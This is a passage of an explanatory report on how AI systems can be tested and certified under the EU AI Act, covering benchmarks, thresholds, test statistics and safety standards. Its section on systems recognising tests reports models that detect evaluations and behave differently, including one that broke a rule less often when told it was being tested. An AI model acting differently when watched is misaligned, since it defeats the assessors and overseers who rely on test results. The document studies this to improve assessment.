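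*Measuring what Matters* (2025) is a systematic review of benchmarks for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The reviewers screened papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, then examined in detail how 445 of them dealt with construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure. They warn that a benchmark's tasks can be weakly linked to that ability without anyone noticing, so a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. They call for better practice and reporting, and provide a checklist for benchmark designers.

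The benchmarks in the review are research tools, so it can't show how well assessors will do under the AI Act. It is still a bad sign for Article 15, which relies partly on benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage. Whoever develops those will probably start from existing research benchmarks.

In a 2025 position paper, Hanna Wallach and colleagues argued that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists face with concepts such as democracy. They want evaluators to define a concept precisely before designing a test for it, a step they think AI researchers often skip. In the Scania case, defining "accuracy" for an intrusion detector would probably have exposed the switch to calibration.

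### Evidence that abstract wording causes trouble

Abstract wording is a common complaint in research on software and regulation. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of this research by Kosenkov and colleagues, in which 96 of the 255 studies that report a challenge (38%) name the abstractness of regulations. This figure counts papers rather than projects that ran into difficulty, and it covers the regulation of software in general.

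Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues also tested their tool, TERE4AI, which uses language models to derive requirements from the Act and adapt them to a particular system using its documentation. It generated 250 requirements for two open-source programs, one that ranks CVs and one that analyses medical scans. Five AI ethics specialists rated a random sample of 37. For nearly all of these, a majority judged the requirement correct, complete, clear and specific to the system.

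This is encouraging for companies that can't afford a lawyer, but it doesn't solve the problem of setting thresholds. The specialists compared each requirement with the passages of the Act it cited, so a requirement could do well by matching them even if it defined "appropriate" no more precisely than the Act does.

The specialists also had to place each program in one of the Act's risk categories. All five considered the CV program high-risk. For the scan program, three chose high-risk, one considered it prohibited and one could not tell. The Act's wording may explain only part of this disagreement, because the documentation left 39 of the 44 facts that the tool looks for unknown.

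### General or sector-specific standards

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that the Act's high-risk uses are too varied for uniform metrics or thresholds. In the melanoma example, the choice between A and B depended on whether *w* was above or below 20. The right weight for melanoma need not suit benefit fraud, where an innocent family may lose its income because of a false alarm. A standard for all sectors can require the provider to justify its weight, but it can't sensibly prescribe one. For the same reason, existing international standards on testing AI mostly describe procedures. A committee for a single sector would know how much harm each kind of error does, how well people currently do the job and where to find realistic data.

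For AI inside regulated products, EU law is already moving in this direction. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that help a manufacturer comply with the AI Act and the relevant product law together. The Commission must also specify, by 2 August 2027, where some AI Act requirements may be limited because a product law already gives equal or better protection. Neither change applies to AI for hiring, exam marking or credit scoring, which the Act covers because of how it is used, not because of a product law.

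There are also good arguments for general standards. Buscemi and colleagues want a shared structure so that assessors in different countries and industries can compare their evidence, and they deliberately left sector standards for medical devices and road vehicles out of their mapping. Without common definitions, a company that sells one model to hospitals and banks might have to calculate "robustness" in two different ways. Writing a set of standards for every sector would also take much longer than writing a single general set, and CEN and CENELEC have already missed their deadlines for the general one.

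A narrower standard may not settle the difficult questions either. The European committee is preparing technical reports on accuracy in computer vision and in language processing, which are limited to particular tasks rather than sectors. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect these reports to avoid explicit guidance on value choices as well.

Bisconti and Galisai propose general standards for methods and sector standards for thresholds. This would reconcile most of these arguments, but only if somebody writes the sector standards, and it is not clear who would write them for hiring programs.

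### Who may set the threshold

If how much a missed melanoma should count is a value judgement, it is fair to ask why a private committee should make it. Before the Act became law, *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, argued that standards bodies "seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy" to make decisions about the Act's protection of fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, later found that 78 of the 143 members of the European committee on AI standards represented companies or consultancies, while 9% represented civil society (Euronews, 2025). These figures don't show who decided any particular clause, but such a balance would make it hard for people affected by AI systems to block a threshold that suited the companies selling those systems.

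Defenders of the system reply that the work needs people who know how to build and test AI, and many of them work for companies. They add that standards are not the final authority, because following a standard is voluntary, the legal requirement still applies, and the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret both. In the *James Elliott Construction* case of 2016, the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and held that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail.

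This is a real check, but it is slow because someone has to bring a case, usually after the harm has occurred. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a program may not know that the program was used, let alone what error rate its provider considered appropriate.

The Commission has shifted its position somewhat. In January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was "not responsible for the content" that standards bodies produce and could only endorse or reject the finished text (European Commission, 2025). It also acknowledged that including fundamental rights in a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge". The group complained to the European Ombudsman that July. It wanted the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes made public, and it wanted consultants to name the clients they represent.

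In its answer to the Ombudsman, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the drafting in detail and check the final text. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee, and by the end of February 2025 about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after the Commission has cited it, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. But the Commission maintained that it may not interfere with a standard's "technical content" if the standard was properly developed and matches the law.

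A threshold is both technical content and a value choice. If the Commission treats it as technical, the committee decides how many missed melanomas are acceptable. The Commission can review the number if it treats the threshold as a legal matter, but the Act's only criterion for judging it is the word "appropriate".

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She thought the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and had reviewed their standards in a meaningful way. But she stressed the importance of transparency for measures that play such a large part in applying EU law, and suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more of it.

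More open committees would help with the decisions that committees make, but European standards bodies usually avoid hard value questions, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note. If the accuracy standard does the same, each provider will choose its own threshold. The complaint that private parties are deciding questions of rights would then be stronger, because a provider decides without even the few civil society members who sit on the committee. The provider must declare its accuracy level to customers, but it gives its reasons in technical documentation for authorities and notified bodies, which a rejected applicant will not normally see. The Commission could set some thresholds itself through common specifications, but it would then have to publicly defend numbers that legislators chose not to write into the Act.

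## How test runs become a pass or a fail

Once a standard sets a threshold, a laboratory has to test the system and decide whether it reached that threshold. One reading is usually enough for a kettle, because its leakage current hardly changes from day to day. But a chatbot can answer a question correctly one day and get the same question wrong the next, even if nobody has changed the chatbot.

Laboratories look for repeatability in a test method, meaning that results agree when the same laboratory repeats the test under the same conditions. They also look for reproducibility, meaning that results agree when different laboratories carry out the same test. If either is poor, a pass or fail depends partly on luck or on the choice of laboratory.

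### Why the same test gives different results

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next word fragment and drawing one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws unlikely fragments. At a temperature of zero it always takes the most probable one, so the same question should always produce the same answer.

In practice, a model at zero temperature often gives different answers to the same question, because computers round numbers. On a computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A server that processes many users' requests together may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests there are. The tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable fragments the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then diverges. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025),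 by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, reports that a model gave 80 different answers when asked one question 1,000 times at zero temperature. When they rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. A laboratory can do the same on its own servers, but not when it tests a model through the provider's public service.

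Results also vary because of the test itself. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, have studied these causes together. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found three published joint exercises, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and none since. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a comparison of chatbots across languages that was part of the second exercise. The third, on AI agents, is the most informative about why results vary. It involved institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report on it in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

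In one part of the study, two agents attempted each of 79 hacking puzzles from the Intercode benchmark ten times. One agent solved 45 of the puzzles (57%) on some attempts but not others, and the other agent did so on 39 (49%). A laboratory that ran the test once would therefore have recorded a pass or a fail partly by chance for about half the puzzles.

The settings had less consistent effects. One agent did worse at temperatures above 0.85, while the other hardly changed, perhaps because its settings already excluded the least likely fragments of text. Changing the instructions lowered the average success rate on Intercode by up to six percentage points, but the effect was not significant in a statistical model of all the runs, so the drop could be noise.

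Faults in the test caused some of the failures. The instructions for one puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Both agents failed every attempt at another puzzle, and in at least one of those attempts the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A laboratory with a better internet connection in its test environment could have reported a higher score for the same agent.

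The other part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, compared two AI graders with human ones. Depending on the language, one AI grader disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient. For example, when an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, humans failed it for partial compliance, while some AI graders passed it because it hadn't finished. The human graders also sometimes disagreed with one another. They had to decide, for instance, whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

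The exercise only partly tested reproducibility. For the hacking puzzles, the institutes agreed on a common set-up and then each varied different settings. This shows how sensitive the results are to those settings, but not how closely nine laboratories would agree on a verdict. The fraud and leakage results come from a single run of 156 tasks for each model and language, so a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks.

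### Right once and right every time

An average score doesn't show how often a system fails on a task it can usually do. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variants. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, then used the results to calculate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a group four times.

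The five best models gave the right answer in 96% to 98% of single tries. They got all 16 right for an average of only 86% of the groups, from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on single tries. If its answers had been independent, the chance of 16 right answers would have been 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%. The real figure is much higher because the model's errors were concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, which can be found with a single run. The other half came from questions that a model sometimes got right, which take repeated runs to find.

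The benchmark also shows that small changes to a question can change the result. In one group of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three variants together accounted for 11 failures. A laboratory that used only one of those three would have reported a nearly perfect result.

These failure rates are probably higher than those in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. The scores also depend on choices that a standard would have to specify. Counting blocked responses as failures lowered the consistency score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from 67.4% to 63.0%. Reducing reasoning before each answer lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 80.5% to 63.1%.

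### More runs or more questions

A tester can reduce the effect of chance on the overall score by repeating each question or by adding new ones. Suppose the tester asks *n* questions *K* times each. Let *B* be the variance in the success rate between questions, and *W* the average variance between runs of the same question. The variance of the overall score is then (*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*.

For example, a test might have 200 questions, with *B* and *W* both equal to 0.1, which corresponds to a score of about 72%. With one run, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 3.2 percentage points. Ten runs reduce it to 2.3, and more runs cannot bring it below 2.2. Asking 400 questions once each also gives 2.2, with a fifth as many answers as ten runs of 200 questions. Seah and colleagues similarly found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

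This calculation treats the questions as a sample from a larger population. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended this approach to AI researchers and gave formulas for planning a test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the announcement of a February 2026 report, calls the result generalized accuracy and contrasts it with benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions only. *B* drops out of the formula for benchmark accuracy, so enough repetition removes nearly all the uncertainty. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

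A certificate nearly always needs generalized accuracy, because buyers will use a hiring program, for example, to rank CVs that were not in the test. The forklift clause in the earlier example depends on it too. The clause's confidence limits make sense only if the test images represent other images, because a detector that runs once, with fixed settings, on a fixed set of images has an exactly known score on that set.

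NIST also recommends the generalized linear mixed model, which is common in other fields but rare in AI. It estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty. In a trial with 22 language models and three benchmarks, it often gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averages did. It can also flag questions whose estimated difficulty looks suspicious. It requires more assumptions about the data than simple averages do, but it allows some checks on them.

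### Decision rules and the two kinds of error

A decision rule specifies how a laboratory allows for uncertainty when it declares a pass or a fail. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, requires a clearly defined rule whenever a customer wants such a verdict. Any rule can pass a system that does not meet the requirement, which harms the people who use it or are subject to its decisions. It can also fail a system that does meet the requirement, which harms the maker. Statisticians call the probability of a false pass the consumer's risk and the probability of a false fail the producer's risk.

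The simplest rule compares the score with the threshold and ignores uncertainty. Under this rule, a system exactly at the limit passes about half the time. The forklift clause is stricter and puts the burden of proof on the maker. If 1,000 of the test images show a person, the detector must find the person in at least 988 of them, although the limit is 98%. A detector with a true rate of 99% misses half as many people as the limit allows, yet it would fail about one time in five.

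### The zero-failure test

When failures must be rare, testers commonly run many cases and accept no failures. If a system fails each case with probability *p* and the cases are independent, it passes all *n* cases with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose a standard requires a failure rate below 0.1% and allows a false-pass risk of 5%. The inadequate system that is hardest to catch fails at exactly 0.1%, and its chance of completing *n* test cases without a failure is 0.999ⁿ. That chance must be no more than 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2, and the laboratory needs 2,995 cases without a failure. For small failure rates, dividing 3 by the maximum rate gives nearly the same answer.

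The test is less attractive to the maker because it can fail a system that meets the standard. A system that fails in 0.05% of cases has half the permitted failure rate, but it has only about a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system would need a failure rate almost 60 times lower than the standard allows.

Allowing a few failures makes a good system less likely to fail the test, but the laboratory then needs more cases to keep the false-pass risk at 5%.

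| Cases | Failures allowed | System at 0.1% passes | System at 0.05% passes | System at 0.01% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 6,300 | 2 | 5% | 39% | 97% |
| 10,520 | 5 | 5% | 57% | over 99% |
| 19,500 | 12 | 5% | 81% | over 99% |

A standard that gives only the false-pass risk lets the laboratory choose the cheapest test plan in the table, which is the one most likely to fail a good system. A better standard would also state the false-fail risk and the failure rate at which a system should nearly always pass.

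"95% confidence" means that an inadequate system has at most a 5% chance of passing, not that 95% of certified systems are good enough. Suppose makers submit 90 inadequate systems that fail in 0.1% of runs and 10 adequate ones that fail in 0.05%. The zero-failure test would pass four or five of the inadequate systems and about two of the adequate ones, so roughly two-thirds of the certified systems would be inadequate.

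The calculation also assumes a perfect grader. If the grader overlooks 30% of real failures, 2,995 clean cases show only that the failure rate is below 0.14%. Failing correct answers is an even more serious error. In an audit of the answers marked wrong in *Humanity's First Exam*, a second AI model judged about 3% possibly correct, or about 0.3% of all answers. An error rate that low hardly affects a benchmark average, but a grader that wrongly failed 0.3% of correct answers would give a flawless system about a one in 8,000 chance of passing the zero-failure test. For limits this strict, the laboratory needs people to check every reported failure and a sample of the passes.

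The other assumption is that the cases are independent. Asking 30 questions 100 times each produces 3,000 answers but not 3,000 independent cases, because many errors recur on the same question. Close variants of a question may be more independent, since Kelly and colleagues found that a model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on the others in the same group. The cases also have to resemble those in real use. Testing a hiring program on 2,995 CVs from software engineers would have shown very little about its performance on CVs from nurses.

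### Failures too rare to count

The required number of cases grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure, which eventually makes testing impractical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, examines aircraft software, for which the strictest requirements allow about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the formula above, a test would need three billion hours without a failure, or around 340,000 years on one computer and 340 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs side by side, since testing could not show that the programs fail independently enough.

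Cars have a weaker requirement but run into the same problem. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The US traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and the test would take longer if there were a death along the way.

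Kalra and Paddock suggested simulation and accelerated testing to supplement road miles, and researchers have since developed both. A simulator can make dangerous situations, such as a car cutting in, a thousand times more common than on real roads. The tester then counts each failure in those situations as a thousandth of one. Shuo Feng and colleagues used a refined version of this idea in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), and reported that it sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. But the tester has to know which situations are dangerous and simulate them realistically, and failures that nobody thought to include stay as rare as before.

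An assessor can also give credit for evidence from before the test. The zero-failure calculation treats a carefully engineered system the same as one about which nothing is known. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), by Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, uses Bayesian statistics to combine prior confidence in a car with its record on the road. This can reduce the distance the car must drive, but the assessor then has to justify the prior confidence, and the maker has an interest in setting it high.

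Most high-risk uses in the AI Act do not need a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion. Software can rank 3,000 CVs in an afternoon, but finding 3,000 realistic CVs for which somebody knows the right answer takes much more work.

### Trying again until the system passes

The 5% risk applies to one attempt. If a maker submits 20 inadequate versions of a system, each with an independent 5% chance of a false pass, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This can happen without cheating, because developers normally produce many versions and release the one with the best results.

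To keep the total risk for 20 versions below 5%, the laboratory can reduce the risk for each to 0.25%, which takes 5,989 cases without a failure instead of 2,995. But a system twice as good as required would then pass only 5% of the time. The laboratory also has to know how many attempts the provider made. Under the AI Act's internal control procedure, Article 9 stops the provider from changing the pass mark afterwards, but that rule does not limit how many versions the provider may try. A standard could require the provider to log every run of the acceptance test, including failed ones.

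Retesting a system on the same cases is worse than retesting it on fresh ones. Suppose a system fails three of the 2,995 cases and the developer learns which three. The developer can correct those three answers and resubmit. If the system gives consistent answers, it is now certain to pass the same cases, although its failure rate in use has hardly changed. The formula no longer applies, because the developer used the test to build the new version.

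The same thing can happen without any resubmission. Language models learn from text collected across the internet, which includes published test questions and discussions of the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which ran the joint exercises, warns in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that systems trained on a benchmark's contents, or even its format, may score higher than they would on unseen data. It suggests keeping the questions or the answers private.

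### Hidden, refreshed and rationed tests

A test owner can protect a test by hiding the cases, replacing them regularly or limiting how often each maker may attempt them. Kelly and colleagues publish 112 of their 544 questions as a sample and keep the other 432 private. In August 2026 NIST started a programme that runs models on blind datasets in a closed environment, at first for image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). The closed environment matters because a laboratory that sends secret questions to a model on the provider's servers reveals them to the provider.

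Keeping a test secret makes its mistakes harder to find. Seah and colleagues traced the puzzle with the wrong file name by reading the instructions and the agents' records, which a maker facing a hidden test could not do. Such mistakes are common. When Kelly and colleagues audited 251 groups of questions that people had found easy, they discarded 115, nearly half, for problems such as ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers or variants that had changed the task. If those groups had stayed in a hidden test, a company that failed because of one would have had no way to show it.

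Hiding the test cases also prevents outsiders from checking them. A rejected job applicant, for example, can't find out whether the test included people with unusual careers. The owner can reduce this problem by publishing the rules for selecting cases, letting an independent expert inspect the full set in confidence, and releasing cases that are no longer used, though each of these steps discloses a little about the hidden cases.

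As with the forklift images, replacing the cases limits leakage but makes scores from different years harder to compare. Rationing attempts keeps a test useful for longer, because developers learn something about the cases from every result, even a bare "pass" or "fail". But a maker that has fixed a real defect may have to wait for its next turn while the defective version stays on the market. For conformity assessment, where an unfair fail can keep a product off the market, the best compromise is probably to keep the cases hidden, have an outsider audit them, and draw a fresh sample for each attempt.

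### When the system recognises the test

Hidden cases do not help if a system can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently. Volkswagen deliberately programmed diesel engines to recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution while it lasted. A language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. In the fraud and leakage tests, Seah and colleagues noticed at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed aware that it was in a simulation. One agent created a false identity as instructed while advising responsible use of "such simulations".

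Models now often recognise a test and guess its purpose, as the OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily act differently. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models, acting as agents, responded to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task, both in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

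In another experiment, a model broke a rule less often when told that it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. With one added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share fell to 7%. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison rests on a single task.

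Since the error can go either way, a laboratory can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. The error can also severely affect the zero-failure test. Suppose a system recognises 95% of the test cases and never fails on those, but fails with probability *b* on the rest. Its failure rate in the test is then 0.05 × *b*. The 2,995 clean cases show that this rate is below 0.1%, which means only that *b* is below 2%. In real use, where there are no tests to recognise, the system could fail up to 20 times as often as the standard allows. The case is deliberately bad and the figures are invented, but running more test cases of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

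A test measures how a system behaves under test conditions, so an assessor who wants to draw a conclusion about its use also needs evidence that it behaves the same way in use. Assessors can take this for granted with a kettle, but not with an AI agent. They might compare test records with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, or make the test hard to distinguish from ordinary work. Seah and colleagues recommend simulated tools that behave like the real ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour. These methods can reveal differences between behaviour in tests and in use that a larger test would miss, though they don't produce a single probability that could be put on a certificate.

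### How NIST's guidance handles uncertainty

NIST has been working on several voluntary documents about testing AI. One of them, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), outlines a text that NIST plans to offer to the international standards committee. It uses "testing" in the narrow sense found in conformity assessment and "evaluation" as the broader term, which also covers methods such as interviews. The distinction helps with vague requirements. If nobody can yet turn a quality into a test, an assessor can still examine it without calling the result a test score.

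The outline acknowledges that many findings about AI will be probabilistic and that some characteristics of large language models probably cannot be established with certainty. It asks evaluators to report how accurate, uncertain and generalisable their results are, and what they could not measure. It treats results as time-bound and says that some plans will need regular re-evaluation. It does not prescribe methods because NIST considers them too unsettled to standardise.

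In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft AI 800-2, which gives more practical advice on choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responded with findings on the reliability of AI agents. The international network's guide, published in July, builds on the same draft. It tells evaluators to check whether a benchmark has enough questions to detect the differences they care about, and to compare automated graders with human judgements on a representative sample. The disagreements of 15% to 41% in the third joint exercise show why that comparison is necessary.

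In August, NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presented a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. The comment period closed on 6 October.

This guidance should make score reporting more honest, but it is mainly about measurement. An evaluator can follow it and report a failure rate of 0.08%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03% to 0.17%. Whether that result passes a limit of 0.1% depends on the decision rule. The system passes if only the measured rate has to be below the limit, but fails if the whole interval does. The standards committee has to choose between these rules, and its choice determines who bears the consequences when the test is wrong.

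## Measurable requirements for safety and security

A failure rate of 0.1% means little until someone defines a failure and decides how to count the opportunities for one. Engineers who build emergency stops and railway signals settled this decades ago by counting dangerous failures per hour. Robustness, security and the hazards of general-purpose AI have their own measures. Some of these are much easier to write into a standard than others, but the easiest ones don't always provide the strongest evidence.

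### Failure rates and safety integrity levels

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as one that stops a press when a sensor detects a hand in the way. The general standard is IEC 61508, whose second edition dates from 2010. The designer estimates the risk the machine would pose without the safety function and compares it with the risk people can tolerate. The gap determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Each higher level requires a failure rate ten times lower.

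| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the upper limit | Probability of failing when needed (low demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | 1% to 10% |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | 0.1% to 1% |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years | 0.001% to 0.01% |

The last column is for functions that the machine needs no more than once a year. The hourly limits apply to functions that it needs more often or all the time.

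The difference matters for the forklift detector, which may miss 2% of people. People walk in front of forklifts every day, so the last column, where 2% falls within SIL 1, doesn't apply. If someone does so ten times in an eight-hour shift, a 2% miss rate means 0.025 failures an hour, which is 2,500 times the upper limit for SIL 1.

Even this calculation assumes that each encounter produces one image. A camera may take five pictures as somebody walks past, and detecting the person in any one of them is enough to trigger the alarm. The detector would miss all five about three times in a billion if its errors were independent, but 2% of the time if an error on one picture meant an error on all five. A test on separate images can't show which case is closer to the truth, so a laboratory can't convert an image score into an hourly rate without also testing on video.

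For hardware, engineers can calculate the hourly figure. They know from records how often relays and chips fail, add up the rates, and install a second channel if the total is too high. Software fails when it receives an input that its designers handled wrongly, not because it wears out, and it fails again when that input returns. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) explains that IEC 61508 and related standards set a maximum failure probability for random faults, but prescribe working methods to prevent systematic errors, such as design mistakes.

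Those methods, which include writing a detailed specification, reviewing the code and running tests that exercise every branch of it, work poorly for neural networks. Nobody can fully specify what a person looks like on camera, which is why developers train a network instead of writing rules. A reviewer can read the code that runs the network, but its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set by training. A few images may execute nearly every line, so complete coverage proves little. A second channel doesn't help much if it contains a copy of the same network, because both copies will miss the same people.

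A learned component's failure rate also varies with operating conditions. The detector might miss 2% of people in a bright warehouse and 20% in a dim one. Calling a network "SIL 2" based on its test score would be a mistake, both because of this variation and because an integrity level describes a whole safety function, from sensor to brake.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

The international standards bodies responded first with the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions.

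The approach assigns each use of AI to one of six levels, according to how much depends on the AI. At level A1, the AI makes automated decisions within a safety function. At level D, the AI is outside the safety function, and the designers have separated it well enough that it cannot affect that function. The designers also assign the technology to a class. Existing functional safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II also needs other known methods, which can cover what the standards do not. No known methods are sufficient for Class III.

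*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) shows how a designer can use this scheme. The system predicts where leaking hydrogen will spread and displays the result to operators. Its designers assigned it to level D because a separate emergency shutdown, built with conventional safety logic, works without the AI. This is sensible, since the shutdown can have an ordinary integrity level. However, the AI can still cause harm if an operator enters a room that the display wrongly shows as clear. The approach is also impossible where no conventional device can do the job, as in a self-driving car, which has no simple backup that recognises pedestrians.

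TR 5469 contains guidance rather than requirements, as the testing company Nemko points out, so a maker can't claim to conform to it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) adopts the identical text as a national standard, so it is no more testable. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements* (TS 22440) is to set requirements, and a second part, outlined in ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*, is to give guidance. In October 2026 the specification was still a committee draft.

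Standards for road vehicles have developed a little faster. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, works alongside ISO 26262, which covers faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation, such as a camera blinded by low sun. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to software that estimates a battery's remaining charge. The engineers first decide which parts of ISO 26262 still apply unchanged. They then derive safety requirements for the AI from those for the whole vehicle, and revise both as they learn what the AI can do. Any error limit therefore comes from the manufacturer's own analysis, and two manufacturers could reach different figures for the same function.

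AI agents need different measures because they take many steps and can do damage at any of them. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests measuring how often an agent takes an unsafe action, whether it waits for confirmation before risky steps, and whether a person can interrupt it. It offers these measures as evidence for a functional safety analysis, not as a replacement for one. Interruptibility is probably the easiest to turn into a requirement, since a tester can interrupt the agent at a thousand random moments and time how long it takes to stop. ISO and IEC already have a specification on the controllability of AI systems, TS 8200, which is listed in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025).

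### Robustness to small changes

Researchers usually define robustness as accuracy under a bounded change to the input. For an image classifier, the robust accuracy at a distance *r* is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly and would still classify correctly after any change no larger than *r*. Researchers commonly measure the size of a change by squaring the change in each pixel value, adding the squares and taking the square root.

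Robust accuracy is difficult to measure because it covers any allowed change to an input. A tester can search for a change that causes an error, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that there is none. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy. A lower limit requires a mathematical guarantee. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave one that works for any classifier.

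Their method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and classifies them all. The most common answer becomes the system's answer. If an opponent changes the image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies shifts slightly too. The old and new clouds overlap so much that only a limited number of votes can change. The answer therefore stays the same for every change smaller than

R = (*s*/2)(z(pA) − z(pB))

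Here *s* is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer, pB is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up, and z is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

For *s* = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the z values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The guarantee assumes the worst classifier that fits these probabilities. For that classifier, a change of 0.3 would reduce the winning share from 90% to about 75%, and a change of 0.64 would reduce it to 50%, where the answer can flip. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier.

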